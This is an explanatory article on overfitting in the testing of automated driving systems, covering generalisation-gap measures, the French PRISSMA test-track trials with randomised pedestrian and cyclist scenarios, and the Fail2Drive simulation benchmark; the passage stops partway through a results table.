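# Overfitting tests for automated driving: unseen and randomised scenarios

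## What it means for a driving system to overfit its tests

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without a human driver, usually only under conditions set by the manufacturer. Before such a vehicle goes on sale, engineers, researchers and public authorities test it in a range of situations, or scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, a lorry blocking the lane or another car cutting in. Much of the driving software now comes from machine learning, in which a training procedure derives the rules of driving from examples instead of engineers writing them out. Such software can pass one scenario because it has become fitted to it, then fail another that a human driver would treat in the same way. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and they look for it by comparing a system's results in familiar scenarios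 with its results in novel ones. A scenario is familiar if it was used in the system's training or tuning, or if the developers knew it in advance. It is novel if neither the system nor its developers have met it in that form.

### Learned perception and learned planning

Designers often divide driving software into a perception system and a planner. The perception system takes raw data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and produces a description of the surroundings, such as the position, heading and speed of nearby cars and the positions of pedestrians. The planner uses that description, along with the vehicle's own speed and route, to produce a path for the next few seconds, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and brake. An end-to-end system combines these stages in one learned model that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Simulators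 also allow a privileged planner, which reads the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of from sensors, so faulty perception cannot cause its mistakes.

Checking the parts of a driving system one by one does not show how the whole system will drive. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out that developers often adapt a ready-made network to their own task by training it further. This changes the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so any earlier check of it no longer applies.

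Training is easiest to see in a system that imitates people. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a real steering wheel and pedals while the computer recorded the camera images and the person's actions. The model was then trained to reproduce those actions from the images. The driver tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a model could not learn to obey them from the recordings.

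Developers keep data for different uses apart, and the EU's AI Act defines the terms in law (European Commission, *Article 3*). Developers use training data to fit the weights. They use tuning data, which the Act calls validation data, to evaluate the trained system and choose settings that training does not adjust by itself. Testing data are for an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. A car on the test track does not normally learn from the test, so any fitting happened earlier. According to Regnier, Piperno and colleagues in *Homologation tests protocols & strategy*, a report from the French research project PRISSMA on approving vehicles that use AI, manufacturers validate a version of the software and then freeze it, generally for a year or more.

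### Scenarios and how testers run them

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, publishes a crossing test in which an adult dummy runs out from the far side of the road at 8 km/h, timed so that a car that didn't brake would hit it with the middle of its front. With the car's speed, the dummy's speed and everything else fixed, this is a concrete scenario. If the tester leaves those values open, it becomes a scenario class, which is a type of situation with free parameters. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses the term logical scenario for a class with a stated range for each parameter, and allows conditions that relate one parameter to another and probability distributions over the ranges. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) explains that a tester can then produce another test by sampling from the ranges.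 A tester can therefore make thousands of new concrete scenarios without adding a new class.

Testers can run a scenario in two ways. An open-loop test feeds recorded sensor data to the system and compares its output with what the human driver did, but the output does not affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, so braking late can lead to a collision. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes a program that did exceptionally well on a popular open-loop benchmark without any camera or lidar input. It only extended the car's past movement forwards, which came close to the human's path because ordinary driving is smooth, but it could not have stopped for a pedestrian.

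Most of the closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced it in *CARLA* (2017), along with ready-made streets, buildings and vehicles. A driving system connected to the simulator receives simulated sensor data and sends back driving commands, which affect what happens to it next in the simulated traffic.

For real vehicles, the manufacturer declares an operational design domain (ODD), which covers the road types, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system works. Regnier and colleagues give the example of a system declared safe up to 30 km/h. Type approval, or homologation, is the official check that a vehicle type meets the rules before anyone may sell it. Its tests also stay within the ODD. If the 30 km/h system hits a dummy at 50 km/h, that is not evidence of overfitting, because nobody claimed it would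 work at that speed.

### Three routes to overfitting

A driving system overfits when it fits the particular examples developers used to train or tune it, so that its score on them overstates its performance on new examples of the same task. Developers can cause overfitting in quite different ways, and a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent another.

The plainest way to overfit is to train on the test scenarios. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) criticise the established CARLA benchmarks because they "typically reuse training scenarios at test time". Even on a new route, success can reflect memorisation if the obstacles, the road users and their arrangement are the same as in the training data. Researchers also make outright mistakes. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* lists training on the towns that a benchmark reserves for validation among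 the errors that recur in published papers.

Developers can also overfit without letting any test scenario into the training data, by choosing between versions of the system according to their test scores. If twenty equally good versions each have an 80 per cent chance of passing any given scenario, and each is run once on the same fifty scenarios, the best of them will pass about 90 per cent on average by luck alone. A developer who reports that score overstates the version's ability by about ten points. Luck plays a large part in closed-loop driving tests, where the same model can score differently from one run to the next. Direct measurements of this kind of overfitting are hard to find in the driving literature. The closest study is *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022), which used CARLA to examine which designs of validation test yield scores that carry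 over to unknown test environments. Because the design makes a difference, there is reason to distrust a score that has already been used to choose a version.

The third route to overfitting is through the engineers. If an authority publishes its protocol, a manufacturer's engineers can adjust sensors, thresholds and training data until the standard dummy in the standard position triggers the brakes. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), warns that manufacturers might optimise for the given scenarios alone and lose safety elsewhere. Regnier and colleagues write that a catalogue of critical scenarios "will be known/learned by AI". These are expert warnings and do not rest on measured cases. Building to a protocol is not wrong in itself, because a braking test is meant to produce cars that brake. It becomes overfitting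 when the braking does not carry over to crossings slightly different from the published one.

Testers usually guard against overfitting by holding some scenarios out of training and tuning. This prevents developers from training on the test, but they can still select a version that suits it if they see the score and try again. CARLA's public leaderboard keeps its test routes secret and runs the submitted code on its own server, but a team that could submit without limit would still learn which version scores best. Engineers who have read the test protocol will also be familiar with its scenarios, even if those scenarios are in no data set.

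### Overfitting and its look-alikes

Suppose a car stops for a single adult dummy on every run. The testers then send out two dummies, one from each side of the road, and the car hits one of them. Regnier and colleagues designed this two-dummy scenario specifically to counter over-learning. Overfitting is one possible explanation for the collision. The planner may have learned to release the brakes as soon as a pedestrian has left the lane, which always works when there is only one pedestrian. Such a rule relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training scenarios but is not the reason the action is right.

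Overfitting is one of several causes of poor robustness, so the car may lack robustness for another reason. ITF, following an international standard, defines robustness as the degree to which a system stays functionally correct "under any circumstances". If the car also misses the single dummy when a strong light shines at it, it lacks robustness, but the cause may be a dazzled camera, which different training scenarios would not fix.

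A failure may also come from a distribution shift, which is a difference between the kinds of situation in training and those in the test. For example, a car trained on drives with thousands of lone pedestrians but no pairs may stop for any new lone pedestrian and still have no adequate response to two. ITF gives the example of a system trained in the dry west of the United States, which may need further validation before anyone relies on it in snow or heavy rain. Few people would call this overfitting in the sense of memorising answers.

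Whether the two-dummy failure counts as overfitting therefore depends on how broadly we define the task. If the task is to stop for a lone adult, two dummies are a different task and the failure comes from distribution shift. If the task is to stop for people crossing the road, two dummies are a new example of the same task, and the perfect score with one dummy overstated what the car could do. The broader definition is the sensible one for a car whose ODD includes ordinary city streets, where pedestrians often walk in pairs.

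The two-dummy test may also be harder in itself. A second pedestrian coming the other way leaves less free road to steer into, and a careful human might do worse too. To rule out this explanation, testers need a comparison driver that has trained on neither scenario, and enough runs to exclude chance.

### The generalisation gap

A simple subtraction measures how much performance falls:

G = S(familiar) − S(novel)

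S is the average score over a set of scenarios, such as the percentage of collisions the car avoids, and G is the generalisation gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same formula to compare training and test situations for systems that learn by trial and reward.

G is the difference between two scores, so it cannot be calculated from one. A car that avoids 60 per cent of collisions in novel scenarios may have avoided 95 per cent in familiar ones, in which case its familiar score was badly misleading. If it avoided only 62 per cent in familiar scenarios, its performance is mediocre in both and overfitting is not its main problem. Similarly, a familiar score of 95 per cent alone cannot distinguish a car that drives well from one that has memorised the course.

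G should be reported alongside the two scores. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that a system that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The same is likely true of a car that never brakes. The two scores must also measure the same thing, or the size of the gap means little. The survey recommends judging systems mainly by their performance in specific settings and using the gap as a supplement, for example where users care more about a dependable score than the highest one.

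Even a correctly measured gap mixes overfitting with shift and difficulty. An intermediate measurement separates them in part. Call a scenario fresh if it comes from the same distribution as the familiar ones but was not among them, such as a lone adult in different clothes at a speed within the trained range. Then

G = [S(familiar) − S(fresh)] + [S(fresh) − S(novel)]

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes essentially this split. It likens the first bracket, the intrinsic error, to classical overfitting and attributes the second, the external error, to a shift in the environment. Suppose a car scores 95 on familiar crossings and 60 on crossings with two dummies. If it scores 93 on new crossings with a lone pedestrian, only 2 of the 35 lost points come from fitting particular examples, and the other 33 come from shift or difficulty. If it scores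 65 on those new crossings, 30 points come from fitting particular examples, and the car has learned little more than the published test.

### A ladder of novelty

Novelty in a test can range from a new jacket on the dummy to a new country. The table orders the kinds that testers use, with the crossing test as the example.

| Rung | What the tester changes | In the crossing test |
|---|---|---|
| Same scenario repeated | Nothing | The adult dummy crosses at 8 km/h, ten times over |
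| Parameters varied | Values within one scenario class | The dummy walks at 5 km/h or wears a yellow jacket |
| Elements recombined | The combination of familiar elements | Two dummies cross, one from each side |
| New scenario class | The type of situation | A pedestrian walks along the lane, ahead of the car |
| New place | Streets, buildings, signs and traffic | The single dummy crosses in an unfamiliar town |

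Repeating a scenario tests nothing new, but it shows how much the result varies when nothing changes. A tester needs to know this before interpreting a difference between scenarios. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise places repetition before interpolation and extrapolation.

The second rung covers both interpolation and extrapolation. If a car has trained on dummies at 5 and 8 km/h, a dummy at 6 km/h lies inside the training range and one at 12 km/h lies outside it. The *Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives only a partial ordering of novelty by difficulty. Values inside a numerical range are likely to be the easiest, followed by unseen combinations of familiar categories, then values outside the range, and finally categories that never appeared in training. A car that copes with two dummies at ordinary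 speed may therefore fail when a dummy runs faster than any in training, even though the faster dummy is on a lower rung.

New places come last because they change so much at once, and they may well be easier than a new scenario class. Researchers have tested driving systems in new places since CARLA's first year. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* used one simulated town for training and kept a second, with a different visual style, only for testing. When a car does worse in the second town, the cause could be the road layout, the look of the buildings or the traffic, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

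## The French test-track trials of 2023 and 2024

The two-dummy crossing comes from PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024 and studied how authorities could approve road vehicles that use AI. The project's white paper, *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), presents PRISSMA as the automated-mobility industry's response to a national programme on making AI secure and certifiable. UTAC, a company that carries out vehicle approval tests, designed one set of track tests for the project and ran them at Montlhéry, south of Paris, where it has a motorway section, mock city streets and a winding road circuit. Other partners tested virtual obstacles, artificial fog and positioning systems, but only UTAC's set had a category of tests for overfitting.

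### Why a published catalogue was not enough

An inspector can check conventional software against a specification, but nobody has managed to write down good driving as a list of exact requirements, which is one reason manufacturers use machine learning. In the project's first protocol, shared in January 2023, Regnier and colleagues therefore treat the AI as a black box that testers can validate only statistically, by putting it through potentially dangerous scenarios. If those scenarios come from a published catalogue, they expect the AI to learn them. A catalogue of well-known critical scenarios also leaves out the rare ones, so a good result on it would be weak evidence of how the AI handles unusual situations, even if the manufacturer had not trained the AI on the catalogue.

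One solution, in their view, is for regulators to require manufacturers to provide a working simulation model of the vehicle and show the data they trained it on. Failing that, the technical service (the body that runs approval tests for the authority) could at least give the manufacturer secret, randomised scenarios. The manufacturer would run them in simulation, first with the software alone, then with the real electronics connected, then with the whole vehicle.

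The proposal's weakness is that the technical service would define the scenarios together with the manufacturer, as corner cases at the limit of the vehicle's ODD, so at most the exact values would be secret. The manufacturer would also see each scenario the first time it was run, so each could be a surprise only once. The project's track-test reports describe no trial of the idea. In those tests, UTAC took the simpler approach of making up new scenarios itself.

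### Four families of test

UTAC grouped its tests by the weakness each was meant to reveal. The table combines run counts from the first protocol with those from the January 2024 revision, which Regnier, Piperno and colleagues describe in *Second Controlled Environment Test Campaign as Part of the Global Homologation Process*.

| Family | What the testers do | Runs of each scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
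| Repeatability | Repeat a known scenario without changing anything | 10 | An adult crosses from the far side at 8 km/h |
| Robustness | Change details of a known scenario | 2, plus a third if one fails | A child sets off at 3 km/h and speeds up to 6 km/h |
| Anticipation | Set up a danger that a careful driver would see coming | 2 | A child stands at the edge of a crossing |
| Random | Stage a scenario invented for the purpose | 2 | Two pedestrians cross from opposite sides |

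UTAC took three scenarios from Euro NCAP to test repeatability: the running adult, a child who comes out from behind an obstruction at 5 km/h, and a cyclist who rides ahead of the car at 15 km/h. It preferred these to the official approval tests because most conventional cars pass those quite easily. The robustness tests vary the same scenarios. The child may carry a backpack or a soft toy, the cyclist may ride so close to the edge of the road that the car would only clip the bicycle, or a strong light may shine at the car.

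Anticipation covers situations that are not yet emergencies, such as a sharp bend with a late warning sign or an obstruction that could hide a pedestrian. The car should warn the driver and slow down gently, at no more than 5 m/s², instead of waiting for emergency braking. UTAC gives the example of a car that must choose between hitting an old woman and hitting a baby, and argues that an intelligent vehicle should have slowed down before it faced that choice.

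In the collision scenarios, a run is a pass if the system reacts and avoids the collision, and a fail if it does nothing or reacts too late. The engineers also record the top speed, the distance left when the car stops and any impact speed.

### The four random scenarios

The random family consists of four scenarios that, in the protocol's words, "(in theory) have never been met by the vehicle". All four rearrange familiar road users and movements. This places them at the level of novelty for recombined elements, one level above the changes of speed and clothing in the robustness tests.

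In one scenario, one pedestrian dummy crosses from the near side of the road and another from the far side. The testers may synchronise them so that both are in front of the car together, or stagger them so that one can leave the lane as the other enters it. A car that tracks only the nearest pedestrian might pass one version and fail the other.

In one scenario, the test car follows another vehicle at the distance kept by its adaptive cruise control. A pedestrian, either an adult or a child, stands still while the lead car passes, then steps into the gap, timed to reach the same point as the test car at the same moment. The lane is normally clear if the car in front has just driven through it, but a test car that relies on this here will hit the pedestrian.

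The test car again follows a lead car, this time with a cyclist ahead of both in the same lane. At a set distance, the lead car swerves around the bicycle, suddenly revealing the slow cyclist to the test car, which would reach the impact point at the same moment as the bicycle. The test car has to switch its target from the lead car to the cyclist and brake in the time the gap allows.

One scenario starts from the Euro NCAP test with the hidden child. UTAC adds a second pedestrian, who begins to cross the car's path before the stationary vehicle and then stops before the impact. If the car treats the hazard as over as soon as the visible pedestrian stops, it may hit the child.

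The last scenario also shows why a tester might use recombination. Each movement in it is ordinary, but a system could have trained on thousands of examples of either one without learning to keep watching for the child after the other pedestrian has stopped.

### What a vehicle would have to achieve

Regnier and colleagues propose choosing one to four of the random scenarios for an approval, based on the vehicle's ODD and weak points. The technical service would run them and verify that the AI-based vehicle's performance is acceptable and "not significantly lower" than the average for vehicles with little or no AI. Authorities and technical services would have to compile these averages and keep them up to date.

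The proposal sets no numerical thresholds for "acceptable" or "significantly", so two technical services could disagree about whether a vehicle had passed the random tests, even with the same results. The robustness rule is much more precise. If one of two runs fails, a third must succeed, and where there are enough results, no more than 10 per cent of the runs against cars and pedestrians may fail, or 20 per cent of those against bicycles.

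A safety audit first identifies the vehicle's limits and likely weak points. The technical service then picks at most six extra scenarios, across all four families, from UTAC's list of 18. If each of the other three families gets at least one, at most three can be random, so the maximum of four random scenarios is possible only if another family is left out.

### The cars of 2023

UTAC wanted vehicles with as much AI on board as possible, and had trouble finding them. It considered a Mercedes S-Class that could drive itself on German motorways, but the system had no approval for French ones and UTAC had no cooperation with the manufacturer. It also looked at two driverless EasyMile shuttles, which used little AI and which the manufacturer had validated only on a few fixed routes. In the end it chose three vehicles:

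- a Volkswagen Golf 8 from normal production, with a driver-assistance function that keeps the car in its lane and slows it for bends and speed limits;
- a Renault Zoe prototype from the French start-up Nexyad, which estimates the risk of a situation and adjusts its speed accordingly;
- a driverless delivery robot from the parts supplier Valeo.

Engineers first drove each vehicle through candidate scenarios without measuring equipment, to see which were worth a proper test. The table shows the results for the Golf and the Zoe from *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, by Régnier, Boudali and colleagues.

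| Vehicle and family | Informal trials | Measured runs |
|---|---|---|
| Golf, repeatability | Hidden child (2 trials) and crossing adult (3): unsuccessful. Cyclist (3): successful | Cyclist: 10 of 10 passed |
| Golf, robustness | Object on the motorway (2): unsuccessful. Cyclist (1) and car on the emergency lane (1): successful | Two sets of ten variations: 9 and 8 passed |
| Golf, anticipation | Roundabout (1): unsuccessful. Badly parked vehicle (1) and misleading sign (1): successful | All successful |
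| Golf, random | None listed | Cyclist revealed by a swerve: "good reaction" |
| Zoe, repeatability | Hidden child (3): unsuccessful. Crossing adult (2) and cyclist (3): successful | Crossing adult: 4 of 5 passed |
| Zoe, anticipation | Stationary car (1): unsuccessful. Roundabout (1) and sharp bend (1): successful | All successful |

The Golf handled the one new scenario it faced. It kept a safe distance from the lead car and, when that car swerved away, settled in behind the bicycle. Régnier and colleagues call the test relevant and feasible. Their report gives the scenario the code for a pedestrian walking along the lane but describes a bicycle, so the code is presumably a mistake.

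The testers dropped every scenario that the Golf failed in informal trials, calling it "not relevant" for this car, and measured only the rest. This makes some sense for a feasibility study, because if a car can't handle one adult crossing the road, testing it with two adds nothing. But it means that the measured pass rates overstate how well the Golf drives. The measured results are also reported inconsistently. Both sets of robustness runs are marked as successful in the results table, and all the tests are described as successful in the text, but the comments under the table list three runs out of twenty in which the car hit the target or the test driver had to step in.

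The informal failures included the hidden child and the running adult, two of Euro NCAP's published scenarios and the kind of test that UTAC feared a car would have learned. A car overfitted to the published scenarios should do well on them and badly on a new one, but the Golf did badly on these two and well on the new one. The results show no sign of overfitting, though they are weak evidence because the trials were few and unmeasured, and the new scenario involved a different type of road user.

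The Golf's predictive speed control may have had little in it that could overfit. The first protocol describes it as a basic function "without AI and machine learning", and the revised version changes this to not much of either. So by UTAC's own description, the Golf would fit better in the reference group of vehicles with little or no AI than among the vehicles whose overfitting the test should reveal.

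The Valeo robot would have been a better subject, since it drives itself, but its pages in the public version of the 2023 report are blank. All that remains is one sentence in the final report, *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, in which Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues credit both the Golf and the robot with "real interesting skills" in some of the new scenarios. They don't list the robot's scenarios or give the number it passed. Neither campaign's report contains a random test of the Zoe, which UTAC considered to have the most AI.

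### The 2024 campaign

For the second campaign, UTAC kept only the Zoe, whose perception system Nexyad had improved since the first. The plan in the revised protocol lists robustness and anticipation as needing more testing. It marks repeatability and random tests "no Need" because the 2023 proposals were "fully OK".

That was a generous judgement. UTAC had shown that it could stage a new scenario on a track, which was one of its aims. It hadn't shown that it could use the scenarios to tell an overfitted car from a sound one, and it had no published reference figures to judge a result against. The engineers, the dummies and the car with the most AI were all at Montlhéry in April 2024, and a few runs with two pedestrians would have given the project its most relevant result.

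The tests UTAC did run in 2024 bear indirectly on the random tests. In the anticipation tests, the Zoe detected the crossing adult in both measured runs, at 30 and 40 km/h, and braked to below 3 km/h with more than 13 metres to spare. It didn't respond in four runs past vehicles standing in the next lane of a motorway, where there was no direct collision risk but a careful driver might have held a foot over the brake. Piperno and colleagues write that the car had reacted poorly to the pedestrian in 2023, and that they could run the crossing in 2024 because its reactions had improved. Yet the 2023 report lists five measured runs of the same scenario, of which the car passed four.

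The robustness tests used a car parked on the emergency lane. The Zoe passed five of the ten runs in the table. Piperno and colleagues stress that they picked these runs from a larger number and that the conditions were severe; they put the success rate over all the runs above 90 per cent. The selection makes the Zoe look worse, unlike in 2023, when it made the Golf look better.

They also suggest that the Zoe failed one test because the parked car stood at an angle of 25 degrees, but their own table doesn't support this. That run was at 60 km/h, and they write that the Zoe passed the same type of test without an angle. The pass they seem to mean was at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h, with the parked car equally far into the lane and no angle, the Zoe failed twice and passed once, when a pedestrian was standing beside the parked car. The angle may well be a real difficulty, since Nexyad confirmed that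 its system struggled with it, but these runs can't show it.

The Zoe passed both runs with a pedestrian standing next to the parked car, but failed the closest matching run without one. This is surprising because a pedestrian makes the scene more complicated. Perhaps the extra figure made the obstacle easier to detect, or perhaps the difference was chance. Either way, a tester can't assume that adding an element to a familiar scene makes it harder, and this also applies to the four random scenarios.

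### What the design can detect

In statistics, a random test is drawn by chance from a defined set, but UTAC uses "random" for a scenario that its engineers have newly devised. The protocol leaves a few details open, such as the gap to the lead car and whether the pedestrian is a child, and its summary mentions building random parameters into the overfitting tests. However, the protocol gives no ranges for the values and no procedure for drawing them. A pass in an invented scenario therefore shows that the car can handle that scenario, but the result does not formally apply to any wider set of situations.

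The reports also do not establish that the scenarios were new to the cars. Lead cars often swerve around slower road users in traffic, and a manufacturer may have trained on many examples. Only the training data could show whether it had, and the reports describe no check of that data. A manufacturer that has trained on many kinds of cyclist has done its job, which counts in the Golf's favour, but any success would then be in a familiar scenario.

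The larger problem is that the proposed requirement compares a car's score in the random scenarios with other cars' scores, whereas measuring a generalisation gap requires comparing it with the same car's score in the published tests. Suppose that conventional cars avoid 70 per cent of collisions in the random scenarios on average. An AI-based car that avoids 95 per cent in the published tests and 70 per cent in the random ones would meet the requirement, despite a gap of 25 percentage points. Another that avoids 55 per cent in both would probably fail, although it has no gap. The requirement therefore doesn't measure overfitting, although it does identify unsafe cars, which is a good purpose for an approval test.

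The reference group still has some value. If the random scenarios are harder than the published ones, the average for conventional cars will fall too. Comparing a car with that average therefore partly accounts for difficulty, which comparing it with its own score on familiar scenarios can't do. The control is imperfect because engineers also tune conventional cars to known tests, so the reference average may include some overfitting.

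UTAC could have made both comparisons with little extra work. Its repeatability tests already put each car through the crossing adult, the hidden child and the cyclist scenarios ten times each. Those scenarios are natural counterparts to the two dummies, the pedestrian who stops short and the cyclist revealed by a swerve. Running the same car through both scenarios in a pair would show how much its performance dropped, and running conventional cars through the same pair would show how much of that drop was due to difficulty. The Golf came closest to this, passing all ten tests behind the ordinary cyclist and reacting well to the one revealed by the swerve.

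Two runs per scenario would still be very few, and chance alone could account for most differences between cars. Such a small number is odd because, according to the protocol itself, AI can only be validated statistically.

The four scenarios appeared in the first protocol and were unchanged in the revised one a year later, and both documents are on the project's public website. By UTAC's own reasoning about catalogues, a manufacturer that expects these tests will prepare for them, and the 18 scenarios would become a slightly longer catalogue. The same protocol already includes the remedy in its passage on secret randomised scenarios. A technical service could publish the general type of situation and withhold the details, or invent a new scenario for each approval and retire it afterwards.

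### The case for a small test

UTAC deliberately kept its proposals modest because approval tests have to be simple and affordable, and authorities in many countries have to be able to run them in the same way. According to Regnier and colleagues, approving a new function usually takes between one and ten tests, and even the most complex automated functions need only 20 to 50. Other researchers in PRISSMA had recommended robustness measures that rely on thousands of results. Simulation might supply those, but at the time the rules didn't let virtual tests replace physical track tests.

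UTAC copied its robustness requirement almost exactly from the UN regulation for automatic emergency braking. Under that regulation, the technical service runs each scenario twice and adds a third run if one fails, and the same limits of 10 and 20 per cent apply to failures overall. UTAC's random tests use the dummies and moving platforms that laboratories already have for Euro NCAP work, and their pass-or-fail results require no new theory of measurement. An authority could adopt the whole package without changing how it approves vehicles.

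The strongest argument for the design seems to be that a single unexpected scenario is cheap to run and can expose gross overfitting, such as a car that stops for the standard dummy and for nothing else. It can't measure how far a car has overfitted, but a regulator who waits for a statistically adequate track test may wait a long time, because every physical run takes money and track time. An unexpected scenario may also change how manufacturers prepare, as long as they can't predict which one will come up. The scheme loses this last advantage if the technical service keeps to four published scenarios.

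### From the project to the UN

PRISSMA couldn't put any of this into force. The international rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose working party on automated and connected vehicles, GRVA, prepares them. France described the project to GRVA in the autumn of 2021, according to UNECE (2021), and gave an update in January 2023. GRVA had discussed overfitting tests early on, but Piperno and colleagues (2024) wrote that neither it nor Euro NCAP was working on a protocol for them, and that UTAC's proposals had yet to go before regulators and manufacturers.

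In September 2024 the French representative presented the project's conclusions. The session report, which UNECE later added to its page *French "Grand Défi program"* (2023), mentions the role of scenarios and evaluation on real roads but not overfitting. The Dutch representative asked whether the project had covered AI that performs the whole driving task, and was told that it had focused on assistance systems. That fits the Golf and the Zoe, but not the Valeo robot. The French representative called the conclusions an input for approvals and promised to share the white paper once it was translated into English.

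Four months later, France submitted document GRVA-21-56, which UNECE's Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles lists under 23 January 2025. Its title, "Evaluate and certify automated and autonomous transport systems incorporating artificial intelligence bricks", is a nearly word-for-word translation of the white paper's French title, so the document is almost certainly the promised English version. UNECE placed it under the agenda item on AI in vehicles.

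It is unconfirmed whether GRVA received any account of the random tests. The white paper covers the whole project in about forty pages, gives track testing about one of them, and refers readers to the separate technical reports for details. GRVA therefore received a summary at most. The full protocol, with its four scenarios and its reference group, would have had to be submitted separately.

GRVA's later work on AI became more general. By June 2025 its parent body had adopted a paper of considerations on AI in road vehicles, according to a later entry in UNECE's *Proposal for a draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and members were discussing a special subgroup. In January 2026 that group reported progress on defining terms and collecting use cases, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Canada's representative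 welcomed the work but warned experts not to consider regulation mature enough yet.

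## Matched pairs of familiar and novel routes in simulation

UTAC could have run the same car through a known scenario and then a close variant at Montlhéry, but this is far easier in a simulator, where collisions cause no real damage and the tester controls the street, the traffic and every object on the road. In April 2026 Gerstenecker and colleagues released Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair stays within the conditions covered in driving models' training, and the other is set in the same place with a single deliberate change.

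### High scores on known types of scenario

Fail2Drive responds to how researchers had been testing end-to-end driving models. Many use *Bench2Drive*, a closed-loop benchmark that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built because most tests at the time were open-loop. It has 220 test routes, five for each of 44 types of scenario, such as an accident site, a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. The routes are about 150 metres long (*Expand-and-Prune*, 2026). Each contains one scenario, so a failure is easy to trace. Earlier CARLA benchmarks used long routes, on which different kinds of failure were hard to tell apart.

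Scores have risen fast. UniAD, a model from 2023, gets 45.8 out of 100, while *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 95.0 for TFv6 and 96.3 for BridgeDrive. PDM-Lite, the privileged planner whose driving many of these models learned to imitate, gets 97.0, only slightly more than the best learned models.

Gerstenecker and colleagues object that CARLA benchmarks in general reuse training scenarios in the test, and these scores are open to the same objection. Ling and colleagues kept every test route out of their own training data, but the standard CARLA scenarios use a small set of objects, arranged the same way each time. For instance, the parked car that juts into the lane is always in the same position.

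A second edition of Bench2Drive, with 220 new routes for the same 44 scenario types, gives some idea of how much the particular routes matter. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both editions. SimLingo, a model that drives from one front camera, completed 67.3 per cent of the old routes without a fault and 70.5 per cent of the new ones. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, went from 67.3 to 70.0 per cent. Neither shows any sign of overfitting to the old routes. A third model, AutoMoT, fell from 75.5 to 66.4 per cent, either because it had overfitted or because the new routes suit it less. At least for the first two, any overfitting must be to the scenario types and the objects in them, and new routes alone can't reveal that.

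### One change in each pair

All 200 routes of Fail2Drive lie in Town 13, a CARLA map reserved for validation that covers about 100 square kilometres of housing, industry and open country. The routes average 219 metres. The two routes in each pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and destination, so an awkward bend or heavy traffic affects both equally and doesn't account for any difference between their results.

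The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes, which Gerstenecker and colleagues sort into four groups. The table gives one example of each.

| Group | Familiar route | Novel route | Right response to the novel route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (5 classes) | An ordinary road | Roadworks in the opposite lane | Drive on |
| Unfamiliar sights that call for steering (3) | A parked car juts into the lane | The parked car stands at an odd angle | Steer round it |
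| Unfamiliar sights that call for braking (5) | A pedestrian crosses | A deer, pig or crocodile crosses | Brake |
| Behaviour (4) | An ordinary road | Trucks or hay bales block the whole road | Stop and wait |

The groups differ considerably in novelty. Rotating a parked car changes one parameter of a known scenario, while a road with no way through is a new class of scenario and requires a response that most models' training never included.

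Developers may not train or fine-tune a model on the routes, the scenario definitions or the new objects. They may use models pretrained on large datasets of real driving, pictures or text, because Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace what data such a model was trained on.

### From a run to a relative drop

Fail2Drive takes its two main measures from Bench2Drive. The success rate (SR) is the percentage of routes that the car completes in the allotted time without any infraction. The driving score (DS) gives partial credit:

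DS = average over all routes of (percentage of the route completed × p₁ × p₂ × …)

Each p is a penalty factor below 1 for one infraction, such as a collision. If the factor is 0.6, a car that finishes the route with one such infraction scores 60, and a car that finishes with two scores 36. Both runs count as failures in the success rate.

The harmonic mean (HM) combines the two:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

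SimLingo has a driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0 on the novel routes, which gives a harmonic mean of 62.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures than an ordinary average is, and it is zero if the model completes no route cleanly.

To compare the halves of the pairs, Gerstenecker and colleagues use the relative drop:

relative drop = 100 × (familiar − novel) / familiar

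SimLingo's success rate is 79.3 per cent on familiar routes and 55.0 per cent on novel ones. The difference, 24.3 percentage points, is the generalisation gap G. Dividing it by 79.3 gives a relative drop of 30.6 per cent.

The relative drop and the gap can rank models differently. UniAD loses 8.7 points and TransFuser++ loses 17.4, but UniAD has the larger relative drop because it succeeded on only 36.3 per cent of the familiar routes.

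### Seven models on both halves

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each and averaged the results. They also ran PDMLite-F2D, an extended version of the rule-based planner PDM-Lite. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| System | Main input | Familiar | Novel | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
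| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
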